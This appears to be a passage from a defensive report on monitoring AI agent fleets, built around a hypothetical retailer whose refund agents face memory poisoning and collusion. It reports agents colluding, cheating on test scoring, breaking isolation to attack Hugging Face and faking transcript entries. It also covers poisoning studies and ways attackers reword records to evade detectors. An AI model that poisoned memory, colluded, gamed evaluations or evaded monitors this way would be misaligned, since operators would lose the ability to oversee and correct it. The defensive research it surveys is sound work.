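Fixed test questions are most useful when the operator knows the right answers. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers, but their chart measured only whether responses changed. An operator could instead have graded the responses to those 40 for correctness. Legitimate learning should not lower that score, but an attack that spread false answers to those questions would, no matter how slowly it spread them.

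An attacker can evade these tests by leaving the answers to the test questions unchanged. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model. A sleeper agent could answer test questions correctly and lie about everything else. The retailer would have to make its tests resemble real customers' messages and change the wording and details often, while keeping the rule behind each question the same. The 3% drop that Anthropic's first tests missed also suggests that a small set of questions can fail to reveal a fault even when nobody is trying to hide it.

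The retailer could write down the rule that every claim for a broken item needs a photograph, and grade its agents' nightly answers against that rule. The test would then catch a decline spread over four months as surely as one that happened overnight. Premise 5 is safest for rules like this, which the retailer can state without looking at recent behaviour. For unwritten habits, such as how readily agents believe a customer, the premise would still depend on a reviewer noticing the change and judging it correctly.

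## Compromise through memory, and the problem of a clean record

Even with a written rule about photographs, the retailer still relies on recordings of past work for everything the rule doesn't cover. Premise 6 is that these recordings are clean. The 1994 method also required uncorrupted data, but that is easier to guarantee for a newly installed file than for a notebook that 500 agents write in all day, often repeating what customers have told them.

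### One false note, from day 1 to day 60

The fraudster's line is a fake notice from head office saying that customers who quote a certain code have already sent their photograph. The retailer's monitor tracks agents' actions against a baseline that the retailer updates every 30 days. About one refund in 20 already goes through without a request for a photograph, because some honest customers send one in advance.

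| Day | What happens | What a behavioural detector could see | Is the note part of self? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent copies the line into the shared notes | An agent writing a note, which happens hundreds of times a day | No |
| 2–40 | Nobody quotes the code. On day 30 the retailer updates the baseline | Nothing, because no agent acts on the note | Its text is, if the baseline includes the notes. Its effect on refunds is not |
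| 41 | An accomplice quotes the code, and an agent finds the note | An agent consulting the notes, as it does before every conversation | As before |
| 41 | The agent pays £50 without asking for a photograph | A refund that resembles one honest refund in 20 | As before |
| 42–60 | More accomplices claim, and agents write new notes about the code. On day 60 the retailer updates the baseline again | A gradual rise in refunds without a request | Yes, both its text and its effect |

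On day 30, a monitor that compares the notes with an earlier copy would start to treat the fraudster's line as normal. A monitor that tracks behaviour might still catch it, because no agent has used the line yet, just as nobody had used Somayaji and Forrest's remote-login backdoor during training.

The chance is small, though. If 100 refunds a day normally skip the request and accomplices add five, the total for days 41 to 60 rises from 2,000 to 2,100. If the refunds are independent, the standard deviation is about 45, so the rise is a little over two standard deviations. By then the retailer has already lost £5,000. After day 60 the extra refunds count as normal.

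### How often false records take hold

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence on six language models. Each model read a document that an attacker had altered to make the model store a false memory about its user. The researchers then started a new conversation without the document and checked whether the memory changed what the model did. The table covers false memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files.

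| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it in a related task, once it was in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false memories, but it usually acted on them when the researchers inserted them directly. A model that rarely stores false memories may therefore still act on those already in its memory. Across all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

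A separate program chose which memories to retrieve, and it returned the false one in at least 94% of related tasks but at most 18% of unrelated ones. So an attacker can make a false record lie unused for weeks simply by making it about something that rarely comes up, like the fraudster's code.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

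How easily an agent can be compromised through memory depends on its memory system as well as its model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five memory systems, placing one malicious passage in something the agent read during its first task. With attacks tuned to each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% of later tasks with Graphiti and 46% with Letta. Graphiti stored some form of the passage every time, but its search returned it in only 31% of later tasks.

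*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that a well-known 2025 attack, reported to insert records successfully over 95% of the time, had mostly been tested under idealised conditions. Yang and colleagues found some support for this kind of doubt. When they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from four fields, the attack affected at most 5% of later tasks. With one system, Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. The retailer's crowded notebook might therefore give it some protection, but less against a note that contains the exact code the accomplice will quote.

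False records can make an assistant less accurate even if they contain no instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to the memory of an assistant that used Claude Sonnet 5, for example that its user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. The share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The false statements were 1.2% of the records, but that figure understates the attack because three of them targeted each of the 120 test questions. The result provides little evidence about questions an attacker has not foreseen.

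### Checks on records and on their use

Karunanidhi's assistant had a filter that screened every new record, and two other studies offer different checks. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes a check that compares each new record with users' past questions and rejects it if it is suspiciously close to them, because an attacker wants the search to find the planted record. Gowda also tests a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the operator adds to every genuine record. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) proposes searching the log of tool calls, rather than the records, for an agent that reads its memory and then sends something out.

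| Check | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the text (Karunanidhi) | 83% of a set of hidden instructions, but 0 of 360 false statements | 3.5% of harmless sentences that contain suspicious words |
| Closeness to past questions (Gowda) | 40%, 20% and 0% of the records from three attacks | None |
| Watermark (Gowda) | 100%, in simulation | None |
| Memory read before sending (Leong) | All 289 successful attacks in which the log showed memory reads | 25% to 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the model |

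Karunanidhi's summary pairs the 83% with a lower false-alarm rate, 1.5%, from a version of the filter without a language model. That version caught 62%. The 0 out of 360 is more believable because Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the filter. Karunanidhi argues that no filter can recognise a false statement from its text alone, because doing so requires already knowing the truth.

Gowda's percentages come from very few records: 10, 15 and 5 for the three attacks. The third attack relies on a special phrase in the user's question, and the detector caught all of its records when the past questions included that phrase. But when an attacker who knew the detector reworded the records, 80% to 100% of them got past it and the search still found them. The detector raised no false alarms on Gowda's 1,000 artificial records, such as reminders and calendar entries, but it may raise some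 outside the test. The retailer's note about a faulty kettle lid, for example, is useful because it is close to what customers ask.

Leong's check is the closest to Forrest's sequences of system calls, and it fails because useful work also involves reading memory and then acting on it. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be true. Leong tried adding a check for outside recipients, but it flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to other companies, and the two checks together still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the method as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that advice.

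The check also misses attacks if the software inserts memories into the agent's context without a tool call. In one comparison on GPT-4.1, the sign appeared in all 80 successful attacks where memory reads were logged and in none of the 141 where they weren't. An operator can fix this gap by logging every retrieval. The log would add little for the retailer, because its agents read the notes before every refund, honest or not.

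*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5. Some cases used one openly harmful record. Others used several records that were harmless until an agent read them together, or a record that, like the fraudster's note, mattered only in a certain situation. The table gives the share of answers that the false records changed as the attacker intended.

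| Defence | One record | Several combined | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Filter that rejects unusual records | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Consistency check on new records | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The filter for unusual records is self–nonself detection applied to memory, and it barely helped against single records. Novelty is a poor warning sign here because a memory is meant to store things the agent didn't know. The consistency check did much better, and in Karunanidhi's test it might have flagged that two records gave different numbers of playlists. But the check would favour whichever record came first, and it would find no contradiction if the fraudster's line were the only note about the code.

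With each defence in the table, the models still answered about 94% of questions correctly when there was no attack. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because a model can answer correctly even if the filter has discarded many harmless records on other subjects.

Another option is to instruct the model not to form memories from documents. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.6 stored 6% of false memories about preferences and beliefs when given carefully tuned instructions, down from 95%. An attack adapted to those instructions raised the share to 65%.

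### Self as an authorised source

All these checks look for something odd in a record or in what an agent does with it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* uses provenance labels instead, which define self as whatever demonstrably comes from an authorised source. The two definitions can give opposite results. On day 61 the fraudster's code is normal, but nobody authorised it. If head office really did excuse owners of a recalled kettle from sending photographs, the new practice would be abnormal even though it was authorised.

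Before an important action, a gate compares a message's label with the minimum trust the action requires. The agent's own earlier reasoning is never enough. Deleting a file, for example, might require a result from a trusted tool or separately authenticated approval from the user.

*Biological Motifs* proves that an attacker can't get past the gate by rewording a message, because the gate checks only the message's label, and the label depends only on the channel the message came through. The paper calls this result intentionally narrow. It assumes that the attacker can't reach a more trusted channel, and it doesn't rule out that untrusted text could confuse the agent about anything the gate doesn't cover.

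The retailer could use such a gate for refunds. The payment system would release the money only if the photograph store confirmed that it held a picture for that order. On day 41 the agent might act on the note, but the payment system would hold the refund. The gate uses no baseline, so what the monitor had learned on day 30 wouldn't affect it.

### Labels that survive storage

A label has to stay with the information when an agent writes it down. The fraudster's words arrived as a customer's message, but on day 41 they come back as a retrieved document. *Biological Motifs* lets operators choose how to rank channels, and one ranking it suggests, for well-kept knowledge bases, puts retrieved documents above users. Under that ranking, the fraudster's words would gain authority by passing through the notes. The proof would still hold, because each message has the correct label for the last channel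 it came through.

Karunanidhi describes a more general argument by Louck (2026) that attackers can disguise an untrusted origin through an agent's own summaries, through a trusted tool that repeats the text, or through several records that seem to confirm one another. Louck's remedy is to permanently label each record with its origin when the agent first writes it. The retailer's note would then stay labelled "from a customer" however often agents summarised it.

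A digital signature can protect that label. The writer's software computes a code from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. An intruder with access to the memory store could not alter a record or its stated origin without invalidating the signature. But the signature doesn't show that the record is true. If agents sign everything they write, the fraudster's note gets a valid signature on day 1. Gowda's watermark has the same weakness, and Gowda acknowledges that the watermark fails silently when an agent stores text automatically.

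The signature must therefore come from someone authorized to make the statement. The retailer could let agents sign observations, such as a courier's delay, but require the refund manager's signature for any change to the rules on proof.

Operators might instead use labels to rank records, so that agents see trusted ones first. In Karunanidhi's system, a record's score includes *w*<sub>s</sub> times its similarity to the question plus *w*<sub>t</sub> times its trust, which is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. If the other parts of the score are equal, a trusted record stays ahead of an untrusted one only while the untrusted record's advantage in similarity is less than

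0.7 *w*<sub>t</sub> / *w*<sub>s</sub>.

With the original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, so the ranking raised accuracy only from 30% to 32%. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 widened the margin to 0.54 and raised accuracy to 48%.

Karunanidhi then labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted and removed the false statements. With the stronger weights, the search did not find the evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. This case is extreme, but the retailer would face a milder form of it. Customers are the first to tell the retailer about faulty kettle lids, and a ranking that placed everything customers said near the bottom would place those reports there too. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited share of the search results for untrusted records, but has not tested this. A gate on refunds avoids the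 problem because agents can still read what customers said.

### Getting back to a clean memory

Suppose the retailer discovers the fraud on day 60. The simplest repair is rollback, restoring the notes from a copy saved before day 1. If the retailer keeps daily copies for only 30 days, every copy contains the fraudster's line. Restoring an older copy would remove the line, but also two months of useful notes, which the agents would have to relearn or the retailer would have to add back one at a time.

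Deleting only the false note would lose less. Gao and colleagues removed the responsible records from what the model saw and asked the same question again. This corrected 96% of the changed answers caused by single records, 89% of those caused by combined records and 92% of those caused by dormant ones. But the researchers knew which records to remove because they had planted them.

The retailer would also have to find any copies. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents that had read the malicious passage sometimes wrote it into new records. When a later search returned the passage, at least one copy came from such a record in 37% to 63% of cases for the tuned attacks and 18% to 40% for the untuned ones, depending on the memory system.

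To trace copies, the software could store with each note a list of the notes the agent could see when writing it. The retailer could then review every note descended from the fraudster's line. This works best if each agent sees only a few notes at a time. If all 500 agents read the whole notebook before every conversation, every note written after day 1 would descend from that line.

A clean copy can also help to find the false note. The retailer could replay a suspicious refund in a test system, once with today's notes and once with a copy that somebody has checked. If the agent asks for a photograph only with the checked copy, one or more of the newer notes probably caused it to skip that request. The retailer could add half of the newer notes to the checked copy, replay the case, and keep halving whichever set causes the fault. With 1,000 new notes and one false one, this takes about ten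 rounds, each with several replays because agents' answers vary. The search may fail if two notes cause the fault only in combination, because halving can separate them.

### The Agent-Native Immune System

The six-layer defence that Shen and colleagues propose covers most of these stages. The last column below applies each layer to the retailer's case.

| Layer | Main function | Possible use against the false note |
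|---|---|---|
| 0. Hardware trust root | Proves an agent's identity with keys held in hardware | Confirms that a genuine agent wrote the note |
| 1. Barrier immunity | Cleans inputs and isolates tools before the agent reasons about them | Removes the line from the chat, if it looks like an instruction |
| 2. Innate defence | Applies fixed rules, known attack patterns and behavioural baselines | Rejects a note without the right signature |
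| 3. Adaptive defence | Creates a new defence after a new attack | Blocks similar notes once somebody has found the fraud |
| 4. Ecological governance | Audits messages and trust between agents | Shows which agents passed the note on |
| 5. Collective immunity | Sends new defences to other agents | Protects the rest of the fleet |

They also define three measures of health. The first is the share of an agent's reasoning steps that are consistent with its goal. The second is the share of its tool calls that it has permission to make, with more weight on sensitive calls. The third describes a group of agents and equals 1 − σ/μ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their health scores.

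On day 41 the retailer's agent could get full marks on the first two measures. Its goal is to refund genuine claims, it reasons sensibly from a note it treats as true, and it has permission to look up orders and pay £50. The third measure can even improve as the agents' scores fall. If half the agents score 1.0 and half score 0.8, the measure is 0.89. If they all fall to 0.5, it rises to a perfect 1 because their scores no longer vary.

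Shen and colleagues want to test each new defence against a collection of harmless behaviour, which they call a thymus simulator. They suggest limiting the autoimmunity rate, here the share of this behaviour that the defence blocks, to 1% to 5%. If those rates applied to the retailer's 20,000 conversations a day, the defence would interrupt 200 to 1,000 harmless ones.

The collection is meant to grow as the agents work, so it also has the problem of keeping its record clean. By day 60 it might include refunds that agents paid because of the code. A defence that blocked such refunds would then appear to block healthy behaviour, and the simulator might reject it. The retailer could avoid this by having a person check each example before it is added.

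We don't know whether the design works. Shen and colleagues call it a conceptual framework, and they had not run large-scale experiments on the autoimmunity rate or how quickly the defences respond. The layers are a useful list of places to put a defence, but evidence that a defence works at any one of them has to come from elsewhere.

### What a correct label leaves out

Provenance can't reveal that an agent was faulty from the start. The agent that has always refused refunds on faulty sale items may have written itself a note that sale items don't qualify. The note's label would correctly name the agent, its signature would be valid, and no outsider would have been involved. A copy of the agent's notes from its first week would contain the same mistake, so replaying cases with that copy would produce the same decisions.

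A true record from a trusted source can also mislead. Suppose the warehouse signs a note saying that one batch of kettles has a faulty lid. Agents that read it start to believe every complaint about a kettle, including complaints about models with a different lid. The note is true and authorised, so a check of its origin would rightly approve it. The retailer could require such notes to state which products they cover and when they expire. That would stop agents from applying this note to next year's kettles, but they might still believe too many complaints about this year's.

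## Collusion and shared failure among many agents

A single note about faulty kettle lids could make all 500 agents too trusting in the same week. Premise 7 is that the operator would still get some sign when agents go wrong together, whether through a shared source of error or collusion.

### Ordinary agents in an abnormal group

The two dozen agents that approve one another's larger refunds without checking could each have a record that looks ordinary. Suppose requests for these refunds go into a shared queue. Each of the retailer's 500 agents makes 20 requests a week and reviews 20, and agents normally approve 95% of what they review. Each colluder picks 10 of its 20 reviews from the other colluders' requests and approves all 10.

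| In one week | 24 ordinary agents | 24 colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests made | 480 | 480 |
| Requests reviewed | 480 | 480 |
| Requests approved | 456 | 468 |
| Reviewed requests that came from the same 24 agents | About 22 | 240 |

Each colluder approves an average of 19.5 requests a week instead of 19, which is well within normal variation. The last row of the table shows the collusion clearly, but the retailer can calculate that row only if it already knows which 24 agents to count.

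It could instead count how often each reviewer handles each colleague's requests. There are about 250,000 pairs of reviewer and colleague. Over ten weeks, about 15 pairs would have five or more requests by chance. The colluders would add about 240 pairs, all among the same 24 agents. The pattern would be much harder to see after one week, when about 200 pairs would have two or more requests by chance and the colluders would add about 40.

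The retailer could also prevent this pattern by assigning reviewers at random. The colluders would then review one another's requests less than 5% of the time.

The same problem arises with prices and votes. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes suppliers' agents that secretly agree who will win each auction and at what price, while every bid looks defensible. If two equally matched bidders each win 10 of 20 auctions, their totals are unremarkable. But if they strictly alternate wins, the probability of that pattern arising by chance is only about 1 in 500,000.

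To find such patterns, a monitor needs records that connect agents with one another:

| Record | Possible sign of collusion | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts or reviews whom | A small group deals mostly with itself | Its members handle the same products |
| Timing | Agents repeatedly act just after one another | A recall brings them all work at once |
| Shared files and notes | Agents leave messages for particular colleagues | They are handing over unfinished cases |
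| Choices in similar cases | Votes or prices move together | The agents have the same correct information |

A standard way to test for a connection is to shuffle the agents' names many times. Let *g* be a measure of the real record, such as the number of pairs with five or more requests, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of that measure in the shuffled records. The score is

*z* = (*g* − μ)/σ.

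A large score means it matters which agents are involved, though the reason may be harmless. Ghanem proposes combining this test with measures of wording, tool calls and timing, but has not yet measured how well the combination works.

The test is easy to get wrong, as Murtuza (2026) found in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki to pass one another answers to research tasks. Murtuza looked for edits that different agents made to the same page at around the same time. The apparent evidence of strong coordination in the first test (p ≈ 0.0005) came from an error. The program had already discarded every pair of edits by a single agent, so all 2.3 million remaining pairs came from different agents, whether or not the agents had coordinated.

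The corrected test instead showed that edits by the same agent tended to cluster in time, rather than edits by different agents. Yet the agents' messages showed that they were coordinating. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33 relevant edits out of 13,692. After sampling the text and adding the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort", Murtuza found 4,320. A volunteer moderator had noticed the unwanted posts without using any of these statistics.

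### Learning what is normal from neighbours

An operator can compare an agent with its neighbours instead of with its own past behaviour. This keeps the baseline from becoming outdated, because the neighbours' behaviour changes along with the work. In *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System* (2013), Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues tested the idea on 20 simulated robots.

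They used the crossregulation model, which explains how two types of T cell might keep the immune system from attacking the body. Effector cells can start an attack, while regulatory cells restrain them. Both types bind to other cells that present fragments of a substance. A regulatory cell can multiply only if an effector cell is bound to the same presenting cell. When the substance is rare, regulatory cells die out and effector cells attack it. When it is abundant, regulatory cells can sustain themselves, and the body tolerates it.

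The robots normally gathered, dispersed, flocked or followed a moving landmark. At each step, the simulation did the following:

1. It described each robot's recent behaviour with a six-bit code. The bits recorded, for example, whether the robot usually had others nearby, whether it turned in response to them and whether it was moving.
2. Each robot counted the codes of its ten nearest neighbours and created simulated presenting cells in proportion. A common code therefore produced many presenting cells.
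3. The robot's simulated T cells multiplied or died, and it exchanged half of them with a neighbour.
4. The robot tolerated a code if the regulatory cells matching it outnumbered the effector cells. If most of a robot's ten neighbours rejected its code, the group classified that robot as abnormal.

No one told the robots which behaviour was normal.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All 20 robots behaved normally | In 79 of 80 runs, robots were tolerated more than 97% of the time on average |
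| One robot had a fault, such as moving in circles | In 14 of 16 set-ups, the group detected it more than half the time in the median run |
| All 20 robots switched from gathering to dispersing or flocking | The group continued to tolerate them in nearly all runs |
| One robot switched from gathering to dispersing | The group detected it more than half the time in the median run |

The last two rows show the strength and weakness of comparing neighbours. If one robot starts dispersing, the others treat it as abnormal, but if they all start together, they treat none as abnormal. For the retailer, this would prevent false alarms during a kettle recall. But by June it would miss that most agents had stopped asking for a photograph, and it would flag the few that still ask.

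A simple majority vote shows how quickly this reversal can happen. Suppose an agent's behaviour counts as normal if at least six of ten randomly chosen other agents share it. The chance that not asking for photographs counts as normal is 5% when 30% of the fleet has stopped asking, and 85% when 70% has stopped. Tarapore and colleagues describe their own method as roughly a majority rule with some tolerance for error.

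A fleet of agents would probably make some of the same mistakes as the robots. The group wrongly rejected two robots that gathered in a separate spot, much as a fleet might reject two agents that handle an unusual product. In other runs, healthy robots began to flock with a faulty one, so its behaviour no longer stood out. A bad habit could also stop standing out if the retailer's agents copied it from the shared notes. The researchers also assumed that every robot's detector worked properly, which is risky if an attacker controls some of the agents.

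Comparing agents with their neighbours is therefore more useful if some of the neighbours cannot pick up the same fault. The ten agents that the retailer keeps on an approved copy of the notes would work, provided they outvote the rest or a person investigates any growing difference between the two groups.

### Many detectors with one blind spot

Forrest and colleagues gave a formula for the benefit of using different detectors at each site. If each of *N* sites misses an intrusion with probability P<sub>f</sub>, the probability that all of them miss it is

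(P<sub>f</sub>)<sup>N</sup>.

With 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, a site with five detectors would miss a random change 77% of the time, but ten such sites would all miss it only about 8% of the time.

The formula holds only if the sites' failures are independent. Randomly chosen detectors can make failures nearly independent when the changes are random, but the sites still share the holes in their matching rule. A hole is a string that no possible detector can match, so if a harmful string falls in one, every site will miss it.

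Copies of a language model could share blind spots in a similar way. Suppose the retailer has ten copies review each conversation, and each copy misses 10% of frauds. If their misses were independent, all ten would miss only one fraud in 10 billion. But if half of each copy's misses came from one shared weakness, such as trusting any message that looks like a notice from head office, at least 5% of frauds would get past all ten. Adding more copies would not lower that minimum.

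Copies of a model make different chance errors because of random sampling, but they still share the blind spots they learned in training. Different models may share fewer blind spots, though they may have learned from similar text. The retailer should therefore measure how often its reviewers miss the same test frauds. If two reviewers each miss 10% of the frauds and their errors are independent, 1% will get past both. If 6% get past both, adding the second reviewer lowers the miss rate from 10% to only 6%.

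### Experiments on detecting collusion

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in agents' activations. They trained small classifiers called probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude, then combined the probes' scores for all the agents in a group. In a blackjack game where colluders passed signals through their public play, the best method for each of four language models achieved an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

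Reading the conversation was much less effective. Given examples from the committee discussions, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive runs. In another environment, where agents colluded without being instructed to, they stated their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The probes worked only partially in environments like this one, so they may have learned features specific to agents instructed to collude.

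Mohsin and Rahman investigated this possibility in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026). In their main experiment, committees of three to eight agents discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a private instruction to steer the group towards the worse option. Others received the same instruction with a note that they had decided to refuse it. A third set had an honest reason to coordinate.

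The table shows how many of 1,000 collusion attempts each detector caught before the vote. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms in 1% of 1,900 harmless discussions.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option | 0% |
| Probe trained by the published method | 6% |
| Two language models that read the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Two trained text classifiers | 18% and 20% |
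| Probe trained to distinguish colluders from refusers and other harmless agents | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse | 45% |

The first row shows that testing these monitors after the vote can make them look more useful than they are. At that point, the same rule achieved an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion because the colluders had already voted for their option. An operator who wants to stop a bad decision needs the alarm before the vote.

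The 86% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe mostly detected the private instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed that instruction from the text the model processed, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe trained on decisions still had an AUROC of 0.73, so activations do contain some information about the choice itself. Probes also identified agents whose collusive goal came from training rather than from an instruction, with an AUROC of 0.995, although they may partly have detected other traces of that training.

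Text monitors had little evidence of collusion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Even a program given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5%.

The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that closely resembles self–nonself detection. It compares an agent's activations with the average for 100 normal messages and flags large differences. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. An operator might still want an alarm about the refusers, since somebody had told them to collude, but the alarms about honest coordinators and ordinary agents are harder to justify.

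Even the 45% result would be hard to use at scale. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, only about 4% of the discussions flagged by a detector with that detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would involve collusion.

Colluders may also change behavior the operator does not measure. In the bluffing game *Liar's Bar*, players can challenge one another. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents with a secret channel largely stopped challenging, while how often they bluffed changed only modestly. A monitor that counted bluffs would have missed most of the effect. The retailer would have a similar problem if it recorded what its agents approved but not which checks they skipped.

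Colluders can also divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time. The defence needed information about which copies belonged together. Recording which agents work together is therefore useful even when no single message is suspicious.

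### Graphs and the spread of harmful messages

Other detectors look for compromised agents in a graph that has a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent sends its answer to another. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses such a graph to score agents on their answers and connections. It then cuts the connections of agents with high scores to stop harmful text from spreading.

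*BlindGuard* (2025) does this without examples of known attacks, so it resembles self–nonself detection. By contrast, G-Safeguard, a comparison method in *SAIGuard* (2026), learns from labelled examples. *SentinelAgent* (2025) examines single agents, the links between them and longer paths through the graph. Its targets include collusion, and it adds a language model that can intervene.

The detector has to act quickly. Suppose one of the retailer's agents believes a false claim, and each agent that believes it convinces two more every round. After five rounds, 243 agents believe it, nearly half the fleet. After that, comparing an agent with its neighbours may make the claim look normal. Real messages may spread more slowly, but in the control-chart simulations one agent's false answer could eventually reach every other agent.

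Cutting off agents automatically also disrupts honest ones. If a detector wrongly isolates 1% of honest agents in each round, and its errors are independent, about 40% of them will have been isolated at least once after 50 rounds. The retailer could reduce the disruption by blocking an agent's notes and refunds while letting it keep answering customers.

A graph would help find the 24 agents that approve one another's refunds only if the detector analyzes groups. A method that compares each agent with its contacts might miss the colluders, because half of the requests they review come from agents that behave just like them. The trust records that agents shared in Darabi and colleagues' immune-inspired system could have the same weakness, since colluders could vouch for one another.

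### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed account of a large group of agents going wrong together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and had switched off some of its usual safeguards.

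Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way around them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test would be scored so they could cheat.

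Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. If a detector had compared these agents only with one another, it would have classified the few that stayed out as abnormal. But the attackers were a small minority of all the agents in the test, so the result would have depended on which agents the operator chose for comparison.

The agents clearly did not act independently, but we can't tell from the incident how much of this was due to their shared model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were also reading the same messages and recruiting one another, so agents running different models might have joined too.

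OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explain how people noticed the problem:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity | Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Another alarm followed an outage of the software store, caused by heavy agent activity | OpenAI took the store offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed testing on 7 July |
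| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's anomaly-detection system connected several signals of an intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruders and published its account on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool detected unusual requests related to identities and access | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack the next day |

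OpenAI therefore had signs before the attack. A more sensitive detector would not have helped on 27 June, because staff already knew about the message board and let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise the significance of the agents' communication in early July.

Hugging Face's experience is better evidence for anomaly detection. Its system used language models to separate important signals from routine ones, and the combination of signals revealed the attack. But Hugging Face does not report how many false alarms the system normally raises. The system also detected the attack from the victim's side, after the agents had got in.

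Whether a self–nonself detector at OpenAI would have caught the agents earlier depends on what it recorded. If it had recorded contact between the agents, even one message would have been abnormal, because they were supposed to be isolated. A simple rule against such contact would have worked equally well. If it had recorded only their use of the software store, many of the messages might have looked like permitted requests, although the number of messages might have raised an alarm.

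The detector would also have needed a baseline free of unauthorised communication. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, so a detector with a baseline from that period could have treated the boards as normal. Counting messages might not have helped either, because OpenAI found that in one training run the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant while the more serious kinds rose sharply.

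Some agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found false entries about tool use in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. These were small tests, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. An operator can reduce the risk of tampering by also keeping records outside the agents' control, such as network traffic logs.

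OpenAI later ran its automatic review of tool calls on records of the attack and found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, and the review judges whether an action is risky rather than whether it is unusual.

Premise 7 held in July only in that the operator received several warnings. The retailer could make better use of such warnings by deciding in advance how to respond to them. For example, if two agents communicate outside the shared notes and the approval queue, the system could suspend their access to refunds until someone has read the messages. This should rarely interrupt honest work, because the agents normally have no reason to use another channel.
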